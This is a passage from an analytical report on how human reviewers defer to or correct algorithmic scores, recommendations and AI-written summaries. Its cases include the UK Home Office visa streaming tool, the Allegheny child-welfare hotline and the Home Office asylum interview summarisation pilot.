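*Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), on monitoring fairness in hiring, includes a measure of this effect called *group exposure*. It weights each position in a ranking by how much attention recruiters give it, which is either observed or assumed to decline at a certain rate down the list. A group whose members cluster near the bottom has little exposure, even if the software excluded none of them. A simpler measure covers only the first *k* places and is more suitable when recruiters rarely look further. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, LinkedIn's recruiter search re-ranked the top results to bring the representation of groups closer to a chosen target.

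### The Home Office's visa streaming tool

The UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" that rated each visa application green, amber or red for risk. Officials made the decisions, and the Home Office defended the tool as only allocating applications. Inspectors examined it twice, so there is unusually detailed evidence of how it affected those officials.

*An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) describes a tool that worked through a series of yes-or-no questions. When staff temporarily deleted one question, some green cases became amber. By 2019 the tool was a database that added up scores for nationality, for immigration breaches by similar applicants, and for details such as age, occupation and travel history, according to *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020). A minister said the system did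 not use AI, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Visas* (2024).

The rating determined how much time an application got. Bolt gives these figures for visit visas at the Croydon office, with results for January and February 2017:

| Rating | Applications | Decisions expected per officer per day | Visas issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 75 | 96.4% |
| Amber | 3,662 | 35 | 81.1% |
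| Red | 6,421 | 25 | 48.6% |

These targets allowed about six minutes for a green case and 17 for a red one. In Istanbul, officers averaged 137 decisions a day in November 2016, or just over three minutes per decision. Amber and red cases also got extra checks, such as verifying documents or telephoning an employer.

The rating also affected supervision. In 2017 managers concentrated their checks on decisions that went against it. By 2019 an officer needed a manager's approval to give a red applicant a visa, or to refuse a green applicant if nothing adverse had emerged. Officers with daily targets therefore had a reason to follow the rating even if they didn't believe it. In Sheffield, red cases also went to more senior staff, at least for student and work applications.

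Croydon still gave visas to about 3,100 applicants rated red in those two months. For settlement applications, where officers were expected to decide only 12 a day, it approved 72 per cent of reds and 63 per cent of ambers, the reverse of what we would expect if officers simply followed the colours. The gap in visit visas is large, but it could have arisen because the tool picked out weaker applications, because the extra checks found more problems, or because officers trusted the rating too much.

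Bolt warned that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool", especially for green cases, which officers decided fastest and managers checked least. When inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them. The Home Office rejected this criticism in its published response, arguing that officers had to assess every application against the immigration rules, whatever its rating.

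The second inspection partly supported the Home Office. Inspectors were confident that officers did not refuse red applications automatically, and Bolt watched an officer grant two linked red applications after examining the evidence. Officers approved 55 per cent of red applications from African visitors and 99.5 per cent of green ones. The inspectors were less sure that officers considered every green case on its merits. Staff at all four offices they visited had some concerns about relying too much on the tool and losing skill in judging risk.

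In June 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the campaign group Foxglove brought a legal challenge to the Home Office's visa algorithm (Trendall, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*, 2020). The charity's barristers set out its case in *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (Monckton Chambers, 2020). It argued that the algorithm's use of nationality was direct race discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, that the algorithm encouraged confirmation bias in officials, and that it was irrational because its own results fed back into it. None of these arguments required a court to find that the rating was itself the decision.

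The Home Office had a partial defence on nationality, because equality law let ministers authorise closer scrutiny of some nationalities. The department kept a list of these nationalities, and UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that applicants from them automatically got a red rating. The claimants replied that the authorisation covered only scrutiny, and that the ratings had influenced decisions. According to the blog, they cited the 2017 inspection as finding that the tool had become a de facto decision-maker, a stronger claim than Bolt's warning of a risk.

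The feedback argument was more robust, because it did not depend on what officers were thinking. A nationality could get on the list by accumulating "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as breaches such as overstaying. At Croydon's 2017 rates, a nationality with only red applicants would collect about 14 times as many refusals per person as one with only green applicants, even if nobody overstayed. This is a worse form of the selective labels problem, because a refused applicant cannot show that they would have gone home on time, and the system also counted the refusal as evidence of risk.

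Some people never reached the rating stage, so they do not appear in any refusal rate. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* reports that universities and charities had stopped trying to bring colleagues from certain countries to Britain.

On 3 August 2020 the Home Office wrote that it would stop using the tool, and it did so that week, before a hearing. Its lawyers added that the redesign did not mean it accepted the allegations, according to The Next Web (2020). Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* reports that the Home Office promised in the letter to have a new process by 30 October.

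The first replacement sorted applications by four criteria: travel history, employment, the length of the trip and its cost relative to income. Applications that met at least three went to junior officers as "non-complex", and the rest went to more senior officers as "complex". A list of nationalities for closer examination returned in October 2021, and a partly automated version followed a month later. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, found that the Home Office still described the arrangement as interim.

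Junior officers told Neal's inspectors that they either issued a visa or passed the application up, so their route was approve-only. But applications they passed up did not count towards their daily target, which gave them a reason to approve. In 81 of 100 sampled files, inspectors found no sign that routing had influenced the outcome. In the other 19, officers' notes said they had taken the routing into account, but staff said this was standard wording. Files are weak evidence either way, since an officer may not notice the influence or write it down. One manager said of the old tool that "red was refuse and green was issue". The approval figures for red cases show that this was an exaggeration, but it suggests how that manager understood the colours.

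Routing still affected how long people waited as well. A visa that arrives too late for the event the applicant wanted to attend, such as a wedding, has the same effect as a refusal. Of the applications that arrived on 1 November 2022, 48 per cent of the complex ones took more than 15 working days, compared with 7 per cent of the non-complex ones.

*An inspection of overstayers*, based on work in 2025, reports that the successor used more than 200 risk profiles and routed 896,185 of 4.2 million visit applications as complex between January 2024 and June 2025. The Home Office builds these profiles mainly from asylum claims linked to earlier visas and from refusals for false statements or documents. The asylum data can cover only people who received a visa. The refusals are more specific evidence than those used for the old list, because each rests on a finding that a statement or document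 was false. But the system suggests extra checks for complex applications, and officers who check more will find more. A profile can therefore lead to refusals that appear to confirm it, even if every finding behind them is correct.

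## Scores and recommendations that reviewers come to follow

The hypothetical employer's recruiter can hire any of the 200 applicants who pass the filter, so a machine score can make any of them less likely to be hired but can't rule them out.

Jonas, whose employment dates the software misread, has a score of 31 out of 100. Suppose the recruiter also rates applicants out of 100, puts forward anyone with at least 60, and gives the machine score a weight of *w*:

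final rating = (1 − *w*) × recruiter's own rating + *w* × machine score

Without the score, the recruiter would rate Jonas at 70 on average. Recruiters' ratings vary from day to day. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of ten points, Jonas has an 84 per cent chance of going forward. If *w* is 0.3, his average rating falls to about 58 and his chance to 40 per cent. The misread dates have cut his chance by more than half, even though the recruiter read his application and was free to put him forward.

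### Why people follow outputs they could reject

Scores influence reviewers partly through *anchoring*, the tendency to give estimates close to a number one has just seen, even if the number is meaningless. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and a pair of dice loaded to total either three or nine. The participants rolled the dice, said whether the sentence should be longer or shorter than the total in months, and then chose a sentence. Those who rolled three chose about five months on average, and those who rolled nine chose about eight.

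A recruiter has better reason to consider a score than a judge has to consider a dice roll, because the score may contain real information. Anchoring means giving the score more weight than that information deserves. It is hard to detect from one file, because a recruiter who trusts good software and one who is anchored to bad software can give the same rating. One explanation of anchoring is that people look for evidence that fits the number. A recruiter who sees a score of 31 before opening Jonas's application may look for his weaknesses.

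A score can also lead people to give more weight to whatever it measures. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021) had 2,140 lay people make simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial or granting government loans. Both decisions involve more than risk, since a defendant has an interest in liberty and a loan applicant may badly need the money. In the bail setting, participants with a risk assessment reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loan setting they became more cautious, which cut government aid by 8.3 per cent. These shifts counteracted the benefit of more accurate predictions. Professionals might react differently, but the effect can occur even when the score is right. If the employer's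 software predicts how long an applicant will stay, a recruiter may start to give that more weight and everything else less.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output even when available evidence contradicts it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews the research and describes two kinds of error. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, as pilots have done in highly automated cockpits. They make commission errors when they act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a doctor orders an unnecessary invasive test. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than human judgement.

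De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a person could in principle find out the truth at the time. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions of what people will do, where everyone makes mistakes. The recruiter's task has elements of both, because she can check Jonas's employment dates now but can only predict whether he will be a good employee.

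Checking takes time, and time pressure can increase overreliance. An extreme case is PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. It compared treatments with the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and sent mismatches to a company doctor to sign off as refusals. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, compared with 50,000 hours at the recruiter's pace of ten minutes per file. According to ProPublica, doctors could sign refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

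Cigna replied that the press had mischaracterised a simple tool for paying doctors faster, and that nobody went without care because it reviewed these claims after treatment. Patients could still have to pay the bill. Cigna's reply also doesn't explain the 1.2 seconds, and a doctor can't assess a claim in that time, biased or not. Patients brought a class action in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their legal claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the refusals were lawful.

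Organisations can also make it more work to reject an output than to accept it. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in immigration enforcement. It applies rules to official records and recommends which cases to consider next and what action to take. In November 2024, the Guardian reported that officials had to give a written explanation if they rejected a recommendation, but not if they accepted one. The report was based on manuals that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained.

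Suppose it takes ten seconds to accept a recommendation and five minutes to reject one. An official who doubts ten of 60 recommendations needs about 48 extra minutes to reject those ten. The employer's recruiter would face a similar choice over Jonas if recruiters had to write the manager a note to hire anyone with a score below 40.

There are legitimate reasons to require officials to explain themselves only when they reject a tool's recommendation. Managers who read the explanations can find faults in the tool, or notice that an official keeps making exceptions for one nationality. Requiring explanations for acceptances would also serve these purposes, but it would take up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

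The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that staff consider each recommendation and that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. In *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the ICO on 18 August 2025, Privacy International alleges that "design nudges" and unclear guidance encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It also complains about a second tool, used in reviews of electronic monitoring, and argues that some of the resulting decisions may be solely automated. The two accounts are compatible, because officials without a target can still have a reason to choose the quicker option. But we can't tell from the rule on reasons alone how often they accept a recommendation they doubt. In October 2026, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the digital rights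 organisation Open Rights Group, still listed IPIC among the tools that the immigration system was trialling or using.

Blame can have the same effect as paperwork. Let *p* be the chance, in the recruiter's opinion, that the score is wrong about an applicant. If the recruiter departs from the score and it was right, the recruiter gets blame *B*. If the recruiter follows it and it was wrong, the blame is *F*. Departing also costs some effort, *c*. A recruiter who wants only to avoid these costs will depart when:

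*pF* > (1 − *p*)*B* + *c*

If both mistakes attract equal blame and departing takes no effort, the recruiter departs whenever the score is more likely wrong than right. If following a wrong score attracts only a quarter as much blame as departing from a right one, the recruiter departs only when *p*, the probability that the score is wrong, exceeds 80 per cent. If departing also requires a written explanation, and the effort weighs a tenth as much as *B*, the blame for departing wrongly, the threshold rises to 88 per cent. If nobody ever blames the recruiter for following the score, the recruiter never departs. A recruiter who also cares about the applicants will depart at a lower threshold, but will still face the effort and possible blame.

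Clerks in Poland's job centres seem to have largely followed a program's profiles of unemployed people. From 2014 the centres put each unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. A clerk asked a set of questions, a program calculated the profile from the answers, and the clerk could change the result. Clerks did so in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to figures that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, helped to publicise. Reported reasons for leaving the result unchanged included lack of time, fear of repercussions from superiors and a belief that the program was objective. The clerks had ample evidence of their own, since they met each person face to face. But they may often have agreed with the program, and the figure would not include cases where a clerk adjusted the answers to get a different profile. Poland's Constitutional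 Tribunal ruled against the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government ended it in 2019.

### What experiments have found

Experiments can tell deference from agreement because researchers control the advice and whether it is right. The results do not support a simple claim that people believe machines.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested that claim in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), which reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants making decisions about teachers' employment saw a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first study, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. Studies with 904 people and then 1,345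 civil servants gave the same result.

This null result suggests that people give a prediction no special authority because it is labelled "algorithm", but they may still follow advice from both algorithms and people too readily. The recruiter might defer to Jonas's score of 31 just as much if a colleague had written it on the file.

The second study also found *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to act on a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm.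 Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that Dutch officials would have resisted the stereotype without it.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test with people who do this kind of work. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do a timed adding task and play a game that measured whether they repaid a loan, and used the results to train models that predicted performance. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the person they chose had done well.

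One group had no AI advice. A second group got advice from a "fair" model, which left out gender and nationality. A third got advice from a "generic" model, which used both, strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. Participants saw how each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade.

The professionals did not follow the advice closely. Even when one applicant had a clearly better overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and they followed the fair model no more than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned more by always following either model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the professionals averse to algorithms.

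Yet the advice still changed who got chosen. Without AI, participants favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against both women and Italians. Advice can have a large effect on a group even when people often reject it. Suppose a recruiter chooses the woman in 55 of 100 pairs of a man and a woman. The software then recommends the man every time, and the recruiter chooses him in 55. Ten more jobs have gone to men, even though the recruiter rejected the advice 45 times and might seem independent to an observer.

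The term "aversion" therefore calls for some caution. The paper also concludes that participants overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences, but its analysis found that those preferences influenced choices equally with and without AI. The professionals brought their own biases to the task, and the advice added to them or offset them. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone cannot be relied on to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

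In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said their role was to represent their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their choices had been right. Without such feedback, a recruiter cannot discover that the software is unreliable about people like Jonas.

Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) found much stronger deference in *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment on résumé screening with 528 people. They simulated AI recommendations with levels of racial bias based partly on those in real systems. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. Some followed biased recommendations even when they thought them poor or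 unimportant.

The studies' different designs probably explain part of the gap between 55 and 90 per cent. Wilson and colleagues kept the candidates' qualifications equal, so participants had little reason not to follow the AI. The European professionals chose between applicants who differed in education, income and interview results, and they had just stated their own preferences. Recommendations may therefore matter most when candidates are close on merit. An employer that has already filtered 1,000 applicants down to 200 will have many such candidates.

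Better software can make reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 résumés with AI help of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the résumés, followed its recommendations more automatically, and assessed applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI. For example, if software is right 85 per cent of the time and the recruiter catches half its errors, 92.5 per cent of the final assessments are right. If better software is right 90 per cent of the time but the recruiter catches only a tenth of its errors, the figure is 91 per cent. As the software improves further, overall accuracy recovers, but mistakes about the applicants it misjudges are still less likely to be caught.

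Training in AI does not fully protect doctors from a language model's wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. One group received sound advice from a model of that period. The other received advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases, and scored about 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning. The sample is small, and the comparison probably overstates how far the wrong advice misled the physicians, since some of the gap may exist only because the second group had correct help with fewer cases.

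In an older online experiment by Biermann and colleagues, described by Walter (2023), participants could neither identify nor improve incorrect recommendations. Walter concludes that organisations should rely on human monitors only where they have proved effective for the case at hand. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that requiring human oversight can lend legitimacy to faulty systems without making them safer.

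### Call screeners who corrected wrong scores

The best field evidence that people can correct a machine comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, using records such as those on past welfare contact, criminal justice and behavioural health. The tool flagged a call as "mandatory" if it predicted a high risk that a child would have to leave home. Workers could still decline to investigate a flagged call if a supervisor approved.

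The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen incorrect scores. Most were close to the correct score, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers saw and did. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls that the law required workers to investigate, calls about cases already under investigation and calls without a score.

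Workers did use the tool to choose which calls to investigate. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it was introduced, probably because the county had no capacity for more. But among calls that the tool would flag if given correct data, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

They also overrode about a third of the flags, although doing so required approval. They investigated 66 per cent of all flagged calls and 57 per cent of those flagged only because of the fault. Since the 66 per cent includes the wrongly flagged calls, the rate for correctly flagged calls must have been higher.

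The workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. If they had followed the scores blindly, they would have investigated calls with the same displayed score at the same rate. Among calls showing between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. They investigated calls that deserved a flag about as often when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct. There was no such clear pattern for scores that were too high, except in the top range.

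A corrected score is still a prediction, so agreeing with it does not prove that a worker was right. But social workers visited the families whose calls led to an investigation. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they opened a case after more than half of the visits where that score had been too low, and after 15 per cent of the other visits. This suggests that the hotline workers had recognised real need. The selective labels problem remains, since nobody visited the families whose calls the hotline workers screened out.

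Less reassuringly, 57 per cent of the wrong flags still led to an investigation, which can be frightening for a family. Some of these calls may have deserved one anyway, since the scores were often only slightly wrong. Without the flags, workers might have investigated fewer of these calls or just as many.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the workers did so well, but they suggest some reasons after talking to county staff. The workers heard the call themselves and could still open the underlying records, where the figures were correct even when the tool had read them as zero. They had also learned to judge calls before the tool existed, and it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. The tool did not explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the wrong inputs, or it might have led workers to think they didn't need to look at the records.

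### When reviewers correct the machine

In some settings, reviewers do not usually defer to scores and recommendations. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a field experiment in which a judge saw risk scores and a release recommendation for randomly selected defendants and decided the other cases without them. Preliminary data showed little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The experiment provides strong evidence about how this judge responded, but only weak evidence about how others would. Thea Snow interviewed front-line officials about the tools they used and found that they mostly combined the output with their own judgement, sometimes ignored it and rarely deferred to it. Interviews may understate deference, because officials who have absorbed a score without noticing will describe the result as their own judgement.

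Reviewers have to get evidence that contradicts the output from another source. The Allegheny workers had the caller's voice and the original records. Cigna's doctors could have checked the patients' files but, according to ProPublica, signed without opening them. The Polish clerks show that reviewers also need time to weigh the evidence and no strong reason to keep quiet. The approval rule in Allegheny shows that reviewers can still disagree with the output when doing so takes an extra step. Workers there could take a doubtful flag to a supervisor, whereas the Polish clerks reportedly feared how their supervisors would react.

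Whether reviewers catch a mistake can also depend on its direction. Allegheny's workers caught mistakenly low scores more reliably than mistakenly high ones, perhaps because people would blame them far more for failing to protect a child than for making an unnecessary visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations with accidental errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Testing reviewers with errors in only one direction could therefore be misleading.

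Departing from a score can also make a decision worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges in Kentucky overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in detention. An employer that simply encourages its recruiter to disagree with scores more often may get more prejudiced decisions as well as more corrected errors.

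A reviewer has a fair chance of catching the mistake in Jonas's case. The correct dates are in his application, the recruiter knows how to read applications, and ten minutes is enough to compare the dates with a score that looks too low. But the recruiter also has a machine-written summary of the application, and if the summary repeats the wrong dates, it will seem to confirm the score.

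## Machine-written summaries that limit what a reviewer can know

A summary can mislead by repeating a mistake, as Jonas's might. A summary with no mistakes and no recommendation can also determine the outcome of a case, because a recruiter who reads only the summary cannot consider what it leaves out.

### Different files with the same summary

Write *x* for an applicant's full file and *S*(*x*) for everything the recruiter sees of it, here the summary and the score. If the recruiter sees nothing else, her choice can depend only on *S*(*x*). So for any two files *x* and *y*:

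if *S*(*x*) = *S*(*y*), then *x* and *y* have the same chance of acceptance

This holds however different the files are, and however careful the recruiter is.

Suppose Lena and Tomas are among the 200 applicants who pass the filter, with equal scores. Both worked in payroll for eight years and then had no job from March 2023 to May 2024. Lena explains in her application that she left to nurse her father until he died. Tomas discloses in his that his employer dismissed him for altering timesheets. Both summaries accurately read, "Eight years' payroll experience. Not employed March 2023 to May 2024." A recruiter who read both applications would be unlikely to treat the two alike, but one who has only the summaries must accept both, reject both, or pick between them at random.

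Better training would not help. Suppose ten applicants have this summary. Seven have a reason for the gap that no employer would mind, and three have one that should rule them out. Accepting all ten produces three mistakes, and rejecting all ten produces seven. No method of choosing from the summaries alone can average fewer than three mistakes.

If the recruiter rejects everyone with an unexplained gap, the rule is the recruiter's own, but it applies to Lena only because the software left out her explanation. The summary itself is hard to call a decision under Article 22. Bygrave takes a decision to mean adopting a stance towards someone, and the summary doesn't do that. Davis and Schwemer read "decision" more broadly and apply their reading to a hypothetical search tool that finds similar cases to help an official decide a welfare claim. They would count measures that lead to a particular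 result, but the same summary could lead one recruiter to interview Lena and another to reject her. The EU's AI Act also treats some purely preparatory tasks more leniently.

### When the reviewer can open the file

The employer can reply that the recruiter is free to open any application. Let *q* be the chance that she does, and let *e* be the share of summaries with a fault that would change the outcome. If she opens files at random and always finds the fault when there is one, the share of applicants she judges on a faulty summary is:

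*e*(1 − *q*)

With 200 applicants and *e* at 10 per cent, 20 summaries are faulty. If the reviewer opens half the files, she catches ten of the faults and misses ten.

A real recruiter is more likely to open a file when something in the summary looks odd. The number of faults she catches then depends on how likely she is to open a file *whose summary is faulty*. Suppose 100 summaries look odd, but only five of the 20 faulty ones are among them. If she opens those 100 files, she still misses 15 faults, more than if she had picked 100 files at random. If she knew which summaries were faulty, she could open just those 20 files and miss none.

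She cannot know this from the summaries. Her choice to open a file also depends on *S*(*x*), so she is as likely to open Lena's as Tomas's. A fault makes her more likely to open the file only if it leaves a trace in the summary, such as an unexplained gap that a careful recruiter may wonder about. If the software leaves out a nursing qualification, the summary looks just like that of someone who never had one. The recruiter would then need another reason to open the file, such as a phone call from the applicant or a rule that she must read every file.

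A reviewer who opens a file may still not read it well enough to notice that its summary is wrong. If she opens half the files with faulty summaries and notices half the faults in them, she corrects only a quarter of the mistakes.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose Lena writes in her application, "I left in March 2023 because my father was dying. I think I'd finished most of the payroll certificate by then, but I'd have to check." Software could distort this in several ways.

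| Kind of error | What the recruiter might read |
|---|---|
| Omission | "Not employed March 2023 to May 2024." |
| Invention | "Worked as a freelance bookkeeper in 2023." |
| Changed emphasis | Three sentences about the gap, then one about eight years' experience |
| Lost uncertainty or voice | "Had completed most of a certificate. Left for family reasons." |

If a machine-written summary invents a detail, somebody can check it, though a reviewer may still miss it. Powell (2026) recounts that in February 2026 Canada refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist at McMaster University with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, relaying the *Toronto Star*, reports that the immigration department's AI had credited her with duties such as "wiring and assembling control circuits". A disclaimer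 stated that an officer had verified all the generated content and that AI had not made or recommended the decision. Once Adé and her lawyer saw the invented duties, they could point to them. If the AI had instead left out half of her real duties, the refusal might have looked like an ordinary finding that she had not proved her experience.

As models improve, they may also continue to omit facts after they stop inventing them. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, mentions a test in which four chatbots answering health questions no longer made errors but still left things out. Summarising files is a different task, but the same result would not be surprising there, because a summary has to leave out most of the file, and which facts matter may depend on a question the reviewer has not yet asked.

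Dropping a speaker's uncertainty from a summary is particularly dangerous where officials judge credibility by comparing accounts. If an asylum seeker said "three or four men, I think" and the summary says "four men", a later mention of three looks like a contradiction. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English adds risks of inaccuracy, partiality and misinterpretation.

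The UK Home Office has measured faults in machine-written summaries since 2024, but its published figures count omissions and inaccuracies together and give no rate for changed emphasis or lost voice.

### The Home Office's asylum interview summaries

The transcript of a British asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense it for the official who decides the claim. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best available models.

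The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024, in two units chosen because they were available. In the first, 60 officials used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used the tool and 15 worked without it. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

Officials with summaries reviewed each transcript an average of 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32 per cent. Samples of decisions from officials with and without summaries passed the Home Office's quality checks at similar rates, so the department concluded that the tool neither improved nor harmed decisions.

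But technical specialists had read every summary before the officials did, and had removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore provides little evidence of what officials do with a faulty summary. It was also too small to test fully whether the tool affected some groups of claimants more than others.

In a survey, 77 per cent of users said that the tool's summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought they contained the right amount of information. Critics often quote the survey's finding that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries. The analysis used only 26 responses, so this probably means six people.

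None of the 11 officials interviewed thought that a summary had influenced their decisions. An official who had read the whole transcript could judge this, but one who had not could hardly notice the effect of a fact missing from the summary. Checking was also laborious, because the summaries had no references showing where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left these out to keep the pilot technically simple.

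The tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July and failed 45, or 22 per cent. They gave 56 summaries a second review and failed 30, about 15 per cent of the original sample. Open Rights Group estimates that the Home Office processed 70,000 cases in those months. If so, specialists checked about three summaries in every thousand, whereas in the pilot they checked them all.

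Both percentages are higher than the pilot's 9 per cent, but the standards differ. In the pilot, missing information was enough for specialists to remove a summary. Now a summary fails if they judge it not useful for getting oriented in the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. Illingworth found that they also score relevance, meaning whether the summary includes the most important facts, but that a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. The share with a serious omission could therefore be higher than 22 per cent, unless specialists also tend to judge such summaries not useful.

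The harm done by the faulty summaries depends on whether officials read the transcripts. Norris told Parliament that they must read all the evidence before deciding, which would make *q* equal to one. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that officials do not have to check the AI's output against the original. Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes saved had been spent reviewing transcripts, and argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. This goes a little too far, because people read faster when they know what to expect, and 49 minutes may be enough for 50 pages. But the figure is equally consistent with officials skipping pages, and the pilot relied on their own reports of what they did.

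The Home Office has an inbox where officials can report bad summaries. It received seven reports in four months, while a failure rate of 15 per cent across 70,000 cases would mean about 10,500 bad summaries. Illingworth attributes the low number to under-reporting, which affects every voluntary channel. Officials would also report few bad summaries if they could not tell them from sound ones.

If claimants saw the AI-written summary of their interview, they could often tell at once what was missing. They may correct the interview record, but the Home Office does not show them the summary or tell them that AI wrote one. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, three barristers commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded that this secrecy is probably unlawful. They argue that fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants about the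 AI and give them the summary. They also see a significant risk that officials who rely on summaries will fail in their duty to consider all relevant evidence. Their opinion is advice to a campaigning organisation, not a ruling.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the Home Office maintains that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools "do not make decisions on claims". That can be true even if a caseworker refuses a claim because a tool's summary left out the fact that would have supported it. The borders inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information while it plans next year's inspections.

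### Chinook and the *Haghshenas* judgment

Canadian courts have faced the same defence. Visa officers in Canada use a tool called Chinook, which the immigration department describes as a way of displaying information from its case system in Microsoft Excel. The department says that Chinook does not use AI for decisions or recommend any outcome, according to Karas and Asadi's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (2026). Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* explains that one module arranges details such as age and marital status in columns, and another offers ready-written reasons for refusal that officers can adapt. Officers can open the application itself while using Chinook. Even without a language model, the columns have the effect of a summary, because two applicants with the same entries look the same to an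 officer who reads no further.

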